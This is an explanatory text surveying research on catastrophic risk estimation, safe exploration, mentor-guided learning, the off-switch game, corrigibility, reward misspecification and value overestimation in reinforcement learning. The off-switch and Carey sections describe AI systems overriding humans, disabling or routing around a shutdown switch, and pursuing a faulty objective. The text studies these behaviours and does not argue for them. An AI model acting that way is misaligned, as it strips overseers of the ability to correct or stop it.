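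Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven in the United States, some people feared that it might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. One reassuring argument was that cosmic rays had caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying anything. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes how Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in this argument in 2005, after the collider had been running on the basis of it for five years. The Earth's survival is not enough to show that such collisions are safe, because even if they often destroyed planets, all observers would live on surviving ones. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this with a model of when planets formed, and still estimated the risk at less than one in a trillion per year.

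### The chance that the calculation is wrong

When experience is uninformative, an agent may calculate a risk from theory instead. Ord and colleagues point out that such a calculation gives the probability of a disaster only on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. If X is the disaster and A is the statement that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

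Suppose a report puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion, its argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the disaster has a one in a thousand chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The total risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

A one in a thousand chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get the dose wrong about 1–2% of the time. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4–8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. The main safety analysis for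 the Brookhaven collider had about 30 steps and put the risk below two in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3% chance of containing an error.

Doubt about a calculation can lower a moderate risk estimate as well as raise it, but when the estimate is one in a billion, almost any alternative is higher. One could also object that the argument gives a reason not to drop a pencil, since nobody can completely rule out that doing so will destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that without any mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out. They also apply the argument to their own paper. Even if the paper has a 90% chance of being wrong, the estimate in the example rises from one in a billion to about one in ten million.

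The weak point is the probability of disaster if the argument fails, which is usually a guess. In the example, changing it from one in a thousand to one in a million would reduce the total to two in a billion. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) quotes the physicist Michelangelo Mangano as putting the odds of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10⁻⁴⁰. The formula shows that we can learn almost nothing about the actual risk from such a number, but it doesn't supply a better one.

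Using independent arguments reduces the risk of relying on a flawed one. If two independent arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano made a layered argument for the Large Hadron Collider's safety, in which each part covers the case where the previous part fails. Although an agent can't learn how often the world ends, it can learn how often its arguments fail by checking its past calculations or testing whether the same model correctly predicts smaller, more common accidents.

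### Traps

In reinforcement learning, a trap is a set of bad situations that the agent cannot leave. Suppose that one of two actions leads to a reward of 1 per step forever and the other to 0 forever, and the agent has no information about which is which. However it chooses, it has at least an even chance of choosing wrongly in either this world or the one with the actions swapped. In that world, its expected regret over T steps is at least T/2, so its average loss per step stays at 1/2 or more however long it runs. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) concludes that most methods with performance guarantees assume either that no mistake is fatal or that many fatal mistakes during training are acceptable.

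A weaker standard requires only that the agent eventually does as well as possible from wherever it has ended up. An agent in a trap meets this standard whatever it does, because its actions there make no difference. The version of Thompson sampling described earlier meets a form of the standard in every computable environment. But Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that guaranteeing even this weaker standard is dangerous.

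An agent that is sure to do well eventually in every computable world must keep trying every plan. Suppose it has tried some plan, such as jumping off a roof, exactly five times and never tries it again. There is a computable world that matches everything it has seen but in which the sixth jump brings maximal reward forever. The agent must eventually do well in that world too, so it has to jump again. The same reasoning applies after every later jump.

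If a plan has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the chance of surviving k attempts is at most 0.99ᵏ, which falls towards zero as k grows. With probability one, the agent is therefore either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning that it loses the ability to bring about its own destruction. The proof assumes that the true world offers no way to secure near-maximal rewards forever, because an agent that found one could stop exploring. The proof also doesn't limit how long this takes, so the destruction may be very far off.

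An agent that maximises discounted expected utility can avoid this because, like Rothschild's seller, it may stop exploring when another trial no longer seems worthwhile. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable given their result, although the agent may then never discover a better option. Without outside help, an agent in a dangerous world must either accept that risk or keep exploring and risk permanent harm.

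### Asking a mentor

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), an agent sees a situation in each round and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has a payoff equal to the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The agent never sees these payoffs, since in reality one sees only whether a catastrophe occurred. Its objective is the product of these payoffs, which is the probability of getting through all the rounds without catastrophe. Its regret is the mentor's product minus its own.

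Multiplying the chances of surviving each round sets a much stricter standard than averaging the losses. Suppose an agent runs for T rounds with an extra risk of 1/√T in each. Its average loss per round falls towards zero as T grows, which usually counts as success. But over 10,000 rounds the extra risk is 1% per round, and the chance of surviving every round is about 2 in 10⁴⁴. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total regret, not just the average, to approach zero.

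Another assumption is that advice carries over between similar situations. If the agent copies what the mentor did in another situation, the probability of avoiding catastrophe differs from what it would be under the mentor's own choice by at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations.

Even so, an agent that asks for help in a shrinking fraction of rounds is, in the worst case, almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The proof divides the situations into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other slightly dangerous, and advice about one section doesn't help with the others. With a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 requests for help, at least 90% of the sections get no advice. The agent guesses there and is wrong about half the time, so it makes around 450,000 mistakes. If L is 1, each mistake carries an average risk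 of catastrophe of 1 in 40,000. The agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is then about 1 in 77,000, whereas the mentor is certain to avoid it.

The agent can safely ask the mentor for help less and less often if the mentor's behaviour follows a simple enough pattern. The agent must know a class of possible rules that contains the mentor's, and the class must be learnable by ordinary standards. One example is the class of rules "operate if the tumour is larger than a certain size", with the size unknown. To learn such a rule, the agent also needs situations that do not cluster too tightly. If an adversary may choose every situation, the class must be even simpler, so that a good learner makes only a limited number of mistakes in total.

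The algorithm asks the mentor for help at occasional random times and learns from the answers to predict what the mentor would do. It also asks before taking an action if the mentor has never taken that action in a similar enough situation. Good predictions limit the number of mistakes, and asking about unfamiliar situations limits how dangerous each mistake can be. Plaut and colleagues prove that both the total regret and the fraction of rounds in which the algorithm asks for help then approach zero.

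### Earning reward as well

An agent could satisfy that objective by doing nothing useful. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend the result to an agent that should also earn reward, in a world with infinitely many situations and no resets. They compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so reward lost by falling into a trap counts against the agent even if it acts as well as possible afterwards.

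The same kind of algorithm works. If the agent has a 1% chance of being diverted onto a worse path than the mentor's at some point in a million steps, and each step is worth at most 1, the expected loss from such diversions is at most about 10,000, or 1% of the maximum. As that chance shrinks, so does the average loss per step. The agent doesn't need to see any rewards, because it does well by behaving like the mentor. For the same reason, the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will do better than the mentor.

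The share of steps on which the agent makes a request falls slowly when situations have many features. With n features, the number of requests over T steps grows roughly as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Ignoring constants, a million steps take about 32,000 requests with one feature and about 530,000 with ten. The agent also has to judge perfectly how unfamiliar a situation is, which Plaut and colleagues acknowledge is a major open problem.

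Cohen, Catt and Hutter's own remedy is an agent called Mentee, which can surpass its mentor. Mentee lets the mentor act when it expects to learn a lot from watching, and otherwise maximises expected reward by its own beliefs. They compared it with three agents that must try everything, on a ten-by-ten grid with permanent traps. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee let the mentor take about 7% of its steps and earned more reward than the mentor and the three other agents, which explored until they fell into traps. However, its safety guarantee covers only exploration, so it can still enter a trap that it wrongly believes is harmless.

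All these methods need a mentor who avoids the traps. The mentor doesn't have to recognise every danger, because they may avoid a complicated and disastrous sequence of actions just by never thinking of it. They might fail to veto the same sequence if an agent proposed it, so letting the mentor choose the action is safer than relying on them to object.

### Pessimism, simulation and near misses

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that selects its most probable models of the world, in order, until their combined probability reaches, say, 99%. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across these models. It hands control to a mentor when the mentor seems likely to do much better, or when every policy has a worst-case value of zero.

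Their safety proof makes use of the fact that a clean record can't rule out a disaster. For any event that has never happened, there is a model identical to the truth except that the event leads to zero reward forever. The two models predict the same observations until the event happens, so the ratio of their probabilities never changes. If the agent is pessimistic enough to keep the frightening model in its set, it will not cause the event. Cohen and Hutter prove that the chance of the agent ever being the first to cause it is at most

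(1 − β) ÷ (c × w)

where β is the share of belief the agent covers, w is its initial probability for the true model, and c is the ratio of the frightening model's probability to the true one's. If w is 1% and c is a tenth, the agent has to cover 99.999% of its belief to bring this chance down to 1%.

Nobody has to list the disasters in advance, because the agent avoids unprecedented events, but this means it also avoids good ones unless the mentor causes them first. The proof also requires the true model to be among the agent's hypotheses, so it doesn't cover agents with incomplete models. In general, the calculation is too large for any real computer.

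Without a mentor, the agent can still decline to act. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm acts only in situations close enough to familiar ones that a mistake would be tolerable, and only where acting hasn't proved harmful. If situations keep coming from the same distribution, its average regret approaches zero. This requires that doing nothing be harmless, as it is for a surgeon before an operation but not halfway through it. Liaw and Plaut prove that no algorithm can guarantee a shrinking average regret if every situation is far from familiar ones.

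Simulation lets an agent make fatal mistakes without real harm, but only those the simulator reproduces. A simulator built by the designers of Castle Bravo would have left out the lithium-7 reaction, because they had overlooked it. After a million simulated runs without a loss, the rule of three bounds the simulated risk at 3 in a million. But if there is a 1% chance that the simulator leaves out a fault that causes a loss in 1% of real trials, that possibility alone adds a risk of 1 in 10,000, and further runs would not reduce it.

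An agent can learn about a rare loss from near misses, without suffering the loss itself. Suppose that 10% of trials produce a dangerous incident and a tenth of those incidents end in a loss, so the risk of loss is 1% per trial. The chance of 50 trials without a loss is 60%, and the chance of 50 trials without an incident is only 0.5%. The agent can therefore learn the rate of incidents quickly, but to calculate its risk it must also know what fraction of them end in a loss. If that fraction were one in a thousand instead of one in ten, the same rate of incidents would mean a risk of 0.01%. When the loss is fatal, the agent can't learn the fraction from its own record, and has to get it from theory or from what happened to others.

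## Proofs and arguments about goals in the wrong order

An agent that misjudges a risk can learn from somebody else's accident, but accidents give an agent no evidence that it has ranked its final goals wrongly, unless its designers have left it unsure of those goals. The people around it may still learn from what it does.

### Why results don't test a final goal

If an agent that maximises expected utility has a fixed utility function, experience can change the probabilities it assigns to outcomes, but not which of two outcomes it prefers.

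The shop agent in the first section values old vegetables now at 9 and fresh ones tomorrow at 5, while the owner values them the other way round. Whenever Supplier B's old vegetables arrive within the hour, the agent scores the delivery at 9, as it expected. If the owner complains, the agent treats the complaint as a fact about the world that matters only if it affects future deliveries.

Learning can make things worse for the owner. Suppose one new supplier delivers quickly and another delivers fresher goods, but the agent doesn't know which is which. It picks at random, and a delivery is worth 7 on average to both the agent and the owner. Once the agent can tell the suppliers apart, it always buys from the fast one, whose deliveries are worth 9 to the agent and 5 to the owner. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, proves that when a choice depends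 on a yes-or-no fact, better information never lowers the expected payoff of an agent that uses it optimally. The proof holds for any payoff function, including one that ranks the outcomes wrongly.

An instrumental goal is different because its rank depends on a belief. If the agent values speed only as a way to increase sales, and finds that freshness increases sales more, it will put freshness first.

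In *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016), the philosopher Steve Petersen argues that an agent can keep an instrumental goal if it serves some further goal and drop it otherwise, but that this testing has to end at a final goal. If the agent replaces its final goal for a reason, that reason appeals to a deeper standard, which must already have been the real final goal. If it has no reason, the change is arbitrary and the agent has learned nothing. Petersen calls this Hume's dilemma, after David Hume's view that beliefs cannot change goals without the help of another goal.

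### An agent that is unsure of its goals

The main remedy is to give the agent the final goal of doing what the owner wants, along with several hypotheses about what that is. The agent then has beliefs about how the owner ranks speed and freshness, and evidence can correct them.

Suppose the agent gives a 50% probability to each ranking. It still learns nothing about the ranking from the deliveries, because old vegetables are equally likely to arrive whichever ranking the owner has. But it can learn from the owner's reaction. Suppose an owner who wants freshness would complain about old vegetables 80% of the time, and one who wants speed would complain 10% of the time. A complaint then raises the probability that the owner wants freshness from 50% to 0.40 ÷ 0.45, or 89%. Fresh vegetables now have an expected utility of about 8.6 and quickly delivered ones 5.4, so the agent changes supplier.

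Uncertainty about its goals makes no difference to an agent that maximises expected utility and cannot learn more about them. Such an agent acts as if the average of its candidate utility functions were correct.

### Reading a written goal as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat even a written reward function as evidence of what its designer wants. A designer usually has particular situations in mind and checks that the reward leads to good behaviour in them. They therefore assume that

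P(written reward given true reward) is proportional to exp(β × V)

where V is the true reward of the behaviour that the written reward produces in the designer's test situations, and β (beta) measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward.

In their example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Her test maps contain no lava, so she doesn't think to penalise it. A reward with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour on those maps. Her reward function is therefore no evidence that lava is harmless, and the robot's probability that she would object to lava doesn't change.

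The robot must also plan cautiously. Suppose a shortcut through lava adds 2 to the robot's reward, but the robot gives a 1% probability to lava reducing it by 100. The shortcut raises expected reward by 2 − 1 = 1, so a robot that maximised expected reward would take it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had the robot sample many plausible reward functions and pick the route with the best worst-case reward. In simulations, this robot entered lava less often than one that took the written reward literally, even when it had no lava detector and worked from 50 raw sensor readings.

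The same reasoning could help the shop agent. If every fast supplier in the owner's tests also delivered fresh vegetables, rewarding speed and rewarding freshness would have led to the same purchases. The agent should then realise that the owner may have meant either, and ask before it buys from a supplier that is fast but not fresh.

The robot's caution would also make it avoid good things that Alice had never thought of, such as a pot of gold. The method also needs at least one of the robot's candidate rewards to be close to the true reward. If none is, the robot may become confident in a wrong one.

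### The off-switch game

An agent that wants to reach a goal normally has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it cannot reach the goal afterwards. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether uncertainty about the goal removes this reason. In the game, a robot considering an action can take it at once, switch itself off, or propose it and wait for a human to either allow the action or switch the robot off.

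Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4.

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, if the human knows the action's value and decides accordingly.

The robot therefore waits. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The robot benefits from the switch because the human's decision carries information about the action's value. If lightning stopped half of all actions regardless of their value, waiting would be worth −1, and the robot would do better to switch itself off.

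Humans also make mistakes. If the human decides wrongly with the same probability m for good and bad actions, waiting is worth 6 − 14m in the example, which is positive when m is below 43%. The table gives the corresponding limit for more confident robots.

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a human who never errs | Error rate above which the robot stops waiting |
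|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find the same pattern in a model where the human errs mostly when little is at stake. They don't think a robot should always defer. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off.

Designers cannot solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would have no basis for choosing which actions to propose. In simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had, and extra uncertainty did more harm when the robot had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise describes the need for a robot to be uncertain enough to defer but certain enough to be useful.

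### When the agent has learned enough

An objection, also visible in the table, is that the robot becomes more certain as it learns what people want, and so loses its reason to defer. A robot that is 99% sure will override a human who errs more than 2% of the time. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports a debate about whether this dependence on uncertainty is desirable or a flaw.

Smitha Milli and colleagues proved that a robot's departures from human orders do no harm on average if its beliefs about the human's goals are correct. People who see such departures as a feature can cite this result. A robot that deferred to someone who makes more mistakes than it does would leave that person worse off.

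The human may also know facts that the robot doesn't. Even a robot that knows exactly what the human values can be wrong about what an action will lead to, so it still has a reason to wait if the human might have noticed a danger. This reason gets weaker as the robot comes to know more about the world than the human does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also mention that a robot with other ways to learn about the human's goals might disable the switch, collect the information and then decide by itself.

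The reply that overriding is harmless holds only if the robot's confidence is justified. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how badly things can go when it is not. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework behind the off-switch game.)

In Carey's example, a risky action is worth 2 to half of all users and −50 to the other half, and a safe action is worth 1 to everyone. The AI system knows these values in 90% of cases. In the other 10%, a programmer's sign error makes it believe that the risky action is worth 2 or 54, so it prefers that action whatever the user says. In 5% of all cases, the system is faulty and the risky action harms the user, which adds 0.05 × −50 = −2.5 to the expected value. No other case is worth more than 2, so the total is at most 0.95 × 2 − 2.5 = −0.6.

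An off switch doesn't help if the system decides whether to obey it, because the faulty version expects at least 2 from carrying on and 0 from stopping. If the designers hard-code the shutdown, the user can order the safe action and switch off any system that disobeys. The expected result is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. But the faulty system will take a route out of the switch's reach if it can find one.

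The designers might try to reward the system for shutting down. A large reward makes even a system without errors shut down, which leaves the user with nothing. A reward equal to what the system expects to lose by shutting down works if avoiding the switch has some disadvantage for the system, but fails if avoiding it brings even a slight gain.

The faulty system can identify exactly what kind of user it is serving and still misjudge the action's value, because it has no hypothesis in which the action does harm. Carey concludes that a shutdown mechanism should depend on one small component that engineers can verify, not on the correctness of the system's whole model of human values.

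*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves a more general limit for environments where an agent can, among other things, tamper with its own reward or shut down. If the agent maximises the expected total of a single reward function, no choice of that function makes it meet all five of the usual criteria for accepting correction in every such environment. The paper instead proposes several reward functions in strict order of priority, so that no amount of success at the task can outweigh a safety goal.

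### Behaviour that fits opposite goals

The agent changed its mind after the complaint about old vegetables only because it assumed that owners complain about things they dislike. Armstrong and Mindermann prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that an agent needs assumptions of this kind.

The proof treats a person as a reward function and a "planner", which covers all the reasoning, habits and biases that turn the reward function into behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function. More observation would not help, because the proof already assumes that the observer can predict everything the person would do.

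Armstrong and Mindermann show that some absurd explanations of a person's behaviour are about as simple as any can be, so choosing the simplest explanation does not rule them out. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the explanation. One absurd explanation is that the person is perfectly rational and wants exactly what they do at each moment. Another is that the person wants nothing and simply behaves that way. Any sensible explanation also has an opposite that is about as simple. An owner who complains about old vegetables may want fresh ones and complain for that reason, or may want old ones and complain about things they like. The program for the second explanation differs from the first only by two minus signs, one on the goals and one on the planner.

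The result depends on the programming language, as AIXI's prior does. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that in ordinary languages the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones because it has to describe people's many biases.

People constantly judge what others want and often agree, so they must share some assumptions that they did not get from observing behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and still hope that a few of them will be enough for an AI to infer people's goals from data. The assumption that people usually choose what they prefer would by itself rule out the perverse owner. But the designer has to supply it, and if it is wrong, the agent's observations won't reveal the mistake.

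### How much harm a wrong goal does

A wrong goal may be harmless, or even helpful, until the agent becomes very good at pursuing it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study agents whose objective includes only some of the things people care about. In one example, people value four features of a recommendation system equally: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. To represent limited attention and screen space, the example caps the sum of the squares of the four amounts at 100. The designers find diversity and well-being hard to measure, so they tell the system to maximise only revenue and engagement quality.

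The table assumes that the system starts with high diversity and well-being, wastes no resources, and cannot push any feature below zero.

| Revenue and quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Score the system maximises | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The score rises throughout, but the true value peaks at 20 and ends below where it started. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large if a feature missing from the objective can fall far enough. The proof assumes that pushing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or bad, for instance because each further unit of revenue is worth less or costs more than the last. The proof applies to any optimisation method.

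People can prevent the loss by changing the objective as they see the results. At the start, a little more revenue adds seven times as much value per unit of resources as a little more diversity, so revenue is a good thing to maximise. Once all four features reach 5, the human should switch the system off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that such repeated updates bring steady improvement if the system changes the world slowly enough for the human to keep up and sacrifices features missing from its objective only when it gets something in return. Companies that retrain their systems on user ratings do something similar, to the extent that the ratings reflect what users want. But if a system might destroy well-being for almost no gain in revenue, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately.

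### What a safe fixed goal would require

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much a designer would have to tell a very capable agent to make a fixed objective safe. They consider objectives that score only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them.

They define catastrophe by comparing two kinds of ignorant agent. A robot that knows nothing about the world or about what people want will probably fall over. The best expected result from such an agent, judged by what people really want, is the "contemporary value", roughly how things stand without AI. An agent that understands the world perfectly but pursues an arbitrary goal could rearrange everything to suit that goal. The best expected result from this agent is the "primordial value", which they expect to be much lower. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below some chosen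 threshold between these two values, so by this definition an agent must be competent to cause a catastrophe.

If the agent is to reach the threshold, the objective must carry at least this much information about what people want:

bits ≥ (1 ÷ a) × KL

KL is the divergence used earlier for coins. Here it compares a coin that lands heads with probability t, the threshold, with one that lands heads with probability b, the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the results behind it. Each outcome has an average probability that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, and a is the highest of these. Describing one good outcome does not help much if it turns out to be impossible, so a designer needs to describe about 1/a good outcomes.

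For t = 0.5 and b = 0.001, the divergence is about 4 bits. If a is one in a billion, the objective needs at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which is less than many training sets contain. Marklund and colleagues, however, suggest that for an agent that maintains a company's software, describing a single acceptable future might take terabytes, and the designer might need millions or billions of such descriptions.

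Nobody has measured these quantities, and the theorem makes the strong assumption that the value of each outcome is independent of the value of every other. Under this assumption, learning that people like one outcome gives no information about whether they would like a nearly identical one. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of similar outcomes that all have the same value. They argue that grouping helps little, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. Grouping would help a great deal if each outcome in a group of 1,000 had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being possible. At least one would then be possible with a probability of 63%, and 1/a would drop from 1,000 to about 1.6.

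The same objective can be useful to a less capable agent. Marklund and colleagues model limited capability as a penalty for moving away from the behaviour of an ignorant agent. If the ignorant agent picks a policy at random, the limited agent picks each policy with probability proportional to exp(λ × score), where λ (lambda) is the strength of optimisation.

Suppose there are a million policies. Half are truly worth 0.6 and score 1, and the other half are truly worth 0.4 and score 0, except for one disastrous policy worth −1, which scores 10 because of a loophole in the objective.

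| Strength of optimisation (λ) | Chance of disaster | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in a million | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.2% | 0.53 |
| 2 | 99% | −0.99 |

Marklund and colleagues prove that however little information the designer can convey, some objective and some strength of optimisation improve on the contemporary value. The proof assumes only that some policies are better than others that look equally good to an ignorant agent. But the theorem doesn't identify the right strength, and in the example, doubling it from 1 to 2 turns a small gain into near-certain disaster. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that developers cannot locate in advance the point where more optimisation starts to make outcomes worse, and therefore need a firm limit on how far they optimise general-purpose systems. Researchers have measured such points in reinforcement-learning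 experiments where they knew the true reward.

Marklund and colleagues, like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, blame objectives that designers set once and never revise. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can prove that revision works, because they assume that the human always sees the state of the world and knows its true value. Marklund and colleagues expect revision to help but leave open when it would be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

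### Whether a capable agent would revise its own goals

Some philosophers think a sufficiently intelligent agent would correct its final goals by thinking about them. Petersen points out that people seem to do this. When Ebenezer Scrooge comes to value good cheer above money, we think his new goals are better, not just different.

Petersen answers Hume's dilemma by arguing that most final goals are too vague to be fixed in the first place. For example, the goal of making as many paperclips as possible leaves open whether staples count, and whether clips count if they are 20 nanometres long or will never hold paper because the machine has turned all the paper into clips. Designers cannot settle every question like this beforehand, so the machine has to work out what its goal is. It can look for the version that fits best with its other goals and its beliefs. Petersen thinks this standard of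 coherence is substantial enough to guide the machine's reasoning but too formal to be a deeper goal.

Petersen then argues from coherence to ethics. Because software can copy and split itself, the machine would see no sharp line between its own future goals and those of its successors, or between its goals and those of its makers. It would ask why its makers wanted paperclips, and end up taking everyone's goals into account. Petersen puts the chance that superintelligent machines would automatically be ethical at about 30%, and makes an exception for machines with simple goals that need no further detail.

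The shop agent falls under this exception, because its values of 9 and 5 are complete and consistent. For vaguer goals, the step from coherence to ethics is the weakest part of the argument. A machine could understand perfectly why its makers wanted paperclips without coming to share their reasons. Petersen also mentions the philosopher Allan Gibbard's objection that a Caligula who wanted as much suffering as possible could be entirely coherent.

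Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued in 2021 that the usual case for worrying about superintelligent AI relies on two meanings of "intelligence". A superintelligent system is supposed to surpass people in almost every field, which must include ethical reasoning. Yet the system in the paperclip story is good only at finding means to a given end. They ask why a system that can work out that it will lose at Go if somebody turns it off could not also work out that killing everyone is bad.

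In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that the system could consider the thought but would have no reason to act on it, because it can judge whether another goal is better only by its present goal. A paperclip maximiser would therefore consider whether caring about ecosystems would lead to more paperclips, which it usually would not. If it switched because ecosystems are worthier, its final goal was never simply to make paperclips.

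Häggström allows for exceptions. A more powerful machine might threaten to destroy every paperclip unless the maximiser adopted a new goal, and offer it a mountain of paperclips if it agreed. The maximiser would then rewrite its goal, because that would lead to more paperclips.

Häggström also accepts that the argument is less secure if there are objective moral truths. A system that discovered such a truth would change its behaviour only if it cared about that truth, unless moral knowledge is motivating in itself, which philosophers dispute. Even if Petersen or Müller and Cannon are right, the agent would improve its goals by reflecting on them, and a record of how its past choices turned out would not be enough.

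## Experiments with reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself so that high-reward actions become more likely. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes this as discovering successful actions and repeating them. Reinforcement learning lets researchers study learning from outcomes under controlled conditions. In a game or simulator, they know the true reward, can often calculate the best policy, and can restart the agent from the same position as often as they like. They can therefore tell a mistake from bad luck, which an observer of the shop agent could not do.

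### Overestimated values

Q-learning is a method from 1989 that keeps an estimate of the future reward from each action in each situation. After every step, it moves the estimate for the action it took part of the way towards

target = reward received + γ × highest estimate in the next situation

Only the reward in the target is an outcome. The other term is the highest of several of the agent's own estimates, so the optimizer's curse makes it too high on average. The inflated target then raises the estimate for the previous situation, which in turn raises the estimate for the one before that. With γ = 0.99 and a fresh overestimate of 0.1 at every step, values end up 9.9 too high.

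van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, checked whether this happens in practice. They studied the deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that learned to play Atari games from the screen, and compared its value estimates with the rewards that the trained agent went on to collect. In the six games they show, the estimates ended up consistently too high, sometimes vastly so. In two games with extreme overestimates, scores fell when the overestimation began. The games had no randomness and each agent trained on 200 million frames, so the errors survived a great deal of experience. Equal overestimates for every action would have done no harm, but these differed from action to action.

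Double Q-learning uses two sets of estimates, learned from different experiences. One set picks the best next action and the other estimates its value, as in cross-fitting. Van Hasselt and colleagues adapted this to DQN by using an older copy of the network for the second set. Rawat reports that on 49 games, Double DQN cut overestimation by a factor of three to five and raised the median score by 20%.

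An older copy of the estimates shares many of the newer copy's errors, so some overestimation remains. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) trained two sets of estimates on separate samples of experience. Their agent overestimated less than Double DQN and outscored it on 47 of 57 games. *Analysis of approximate linear programming solution to Markov decision problem* (2025) found that even the original double method kept a small upward bias in a textbook problem with two situations. All these improvements came from changing the calculation, not the kind of outcome that the agents learned from.

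### Planning with a wrong model

Some agents learn a model of the world and use it to plan. They predict the results of many action sequences and carry out the one with the best predicted result. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) points out that trial and error does not correct the model's mistakes during this search, because the agents see no real outcomes.

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how a planner's success changes as it searches for longer. In one of their tasks, an agent has to get through a door in a wall to reach a goal. The planner samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 whose predicted results are closest to the goal, samples new sequences around those, and repeats this for 30 rounds. Tian and colleagues executed the current plan after every round. The plans solved 56% of 148 problems after 11 rounds and 39% after 30.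 When the search was extended to 60 rounds, they solved 28%. The predicted results kept improving. The plans from round 30 failed on 64 of the 122 problems that an earlier plan had solved.

The planner increasingly chose plans that the model was wrong about, as the optimizer's curse would suggest. In round 10, when two candidate plans were both carried out, the actual difference between them was on average 85% of the predicted difference. By round 20, it had fallen to 44%.

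The cause was a fault in the training data, in which the agent moved twice as far in the images as in the recorded positions. The model therefore underestimated how far an action would move the agent. Further training on the same data left success at 42% on a set of 50 problems, while the same training with corrected positions brought it to 84%. Tian and colleagues also found a remedy that doesn't change the data. A small network infers which actions would produce the predicted states, and the planner penalises plans whose actions differ from those. This raised success on the full set of problems from 39% to 76%.

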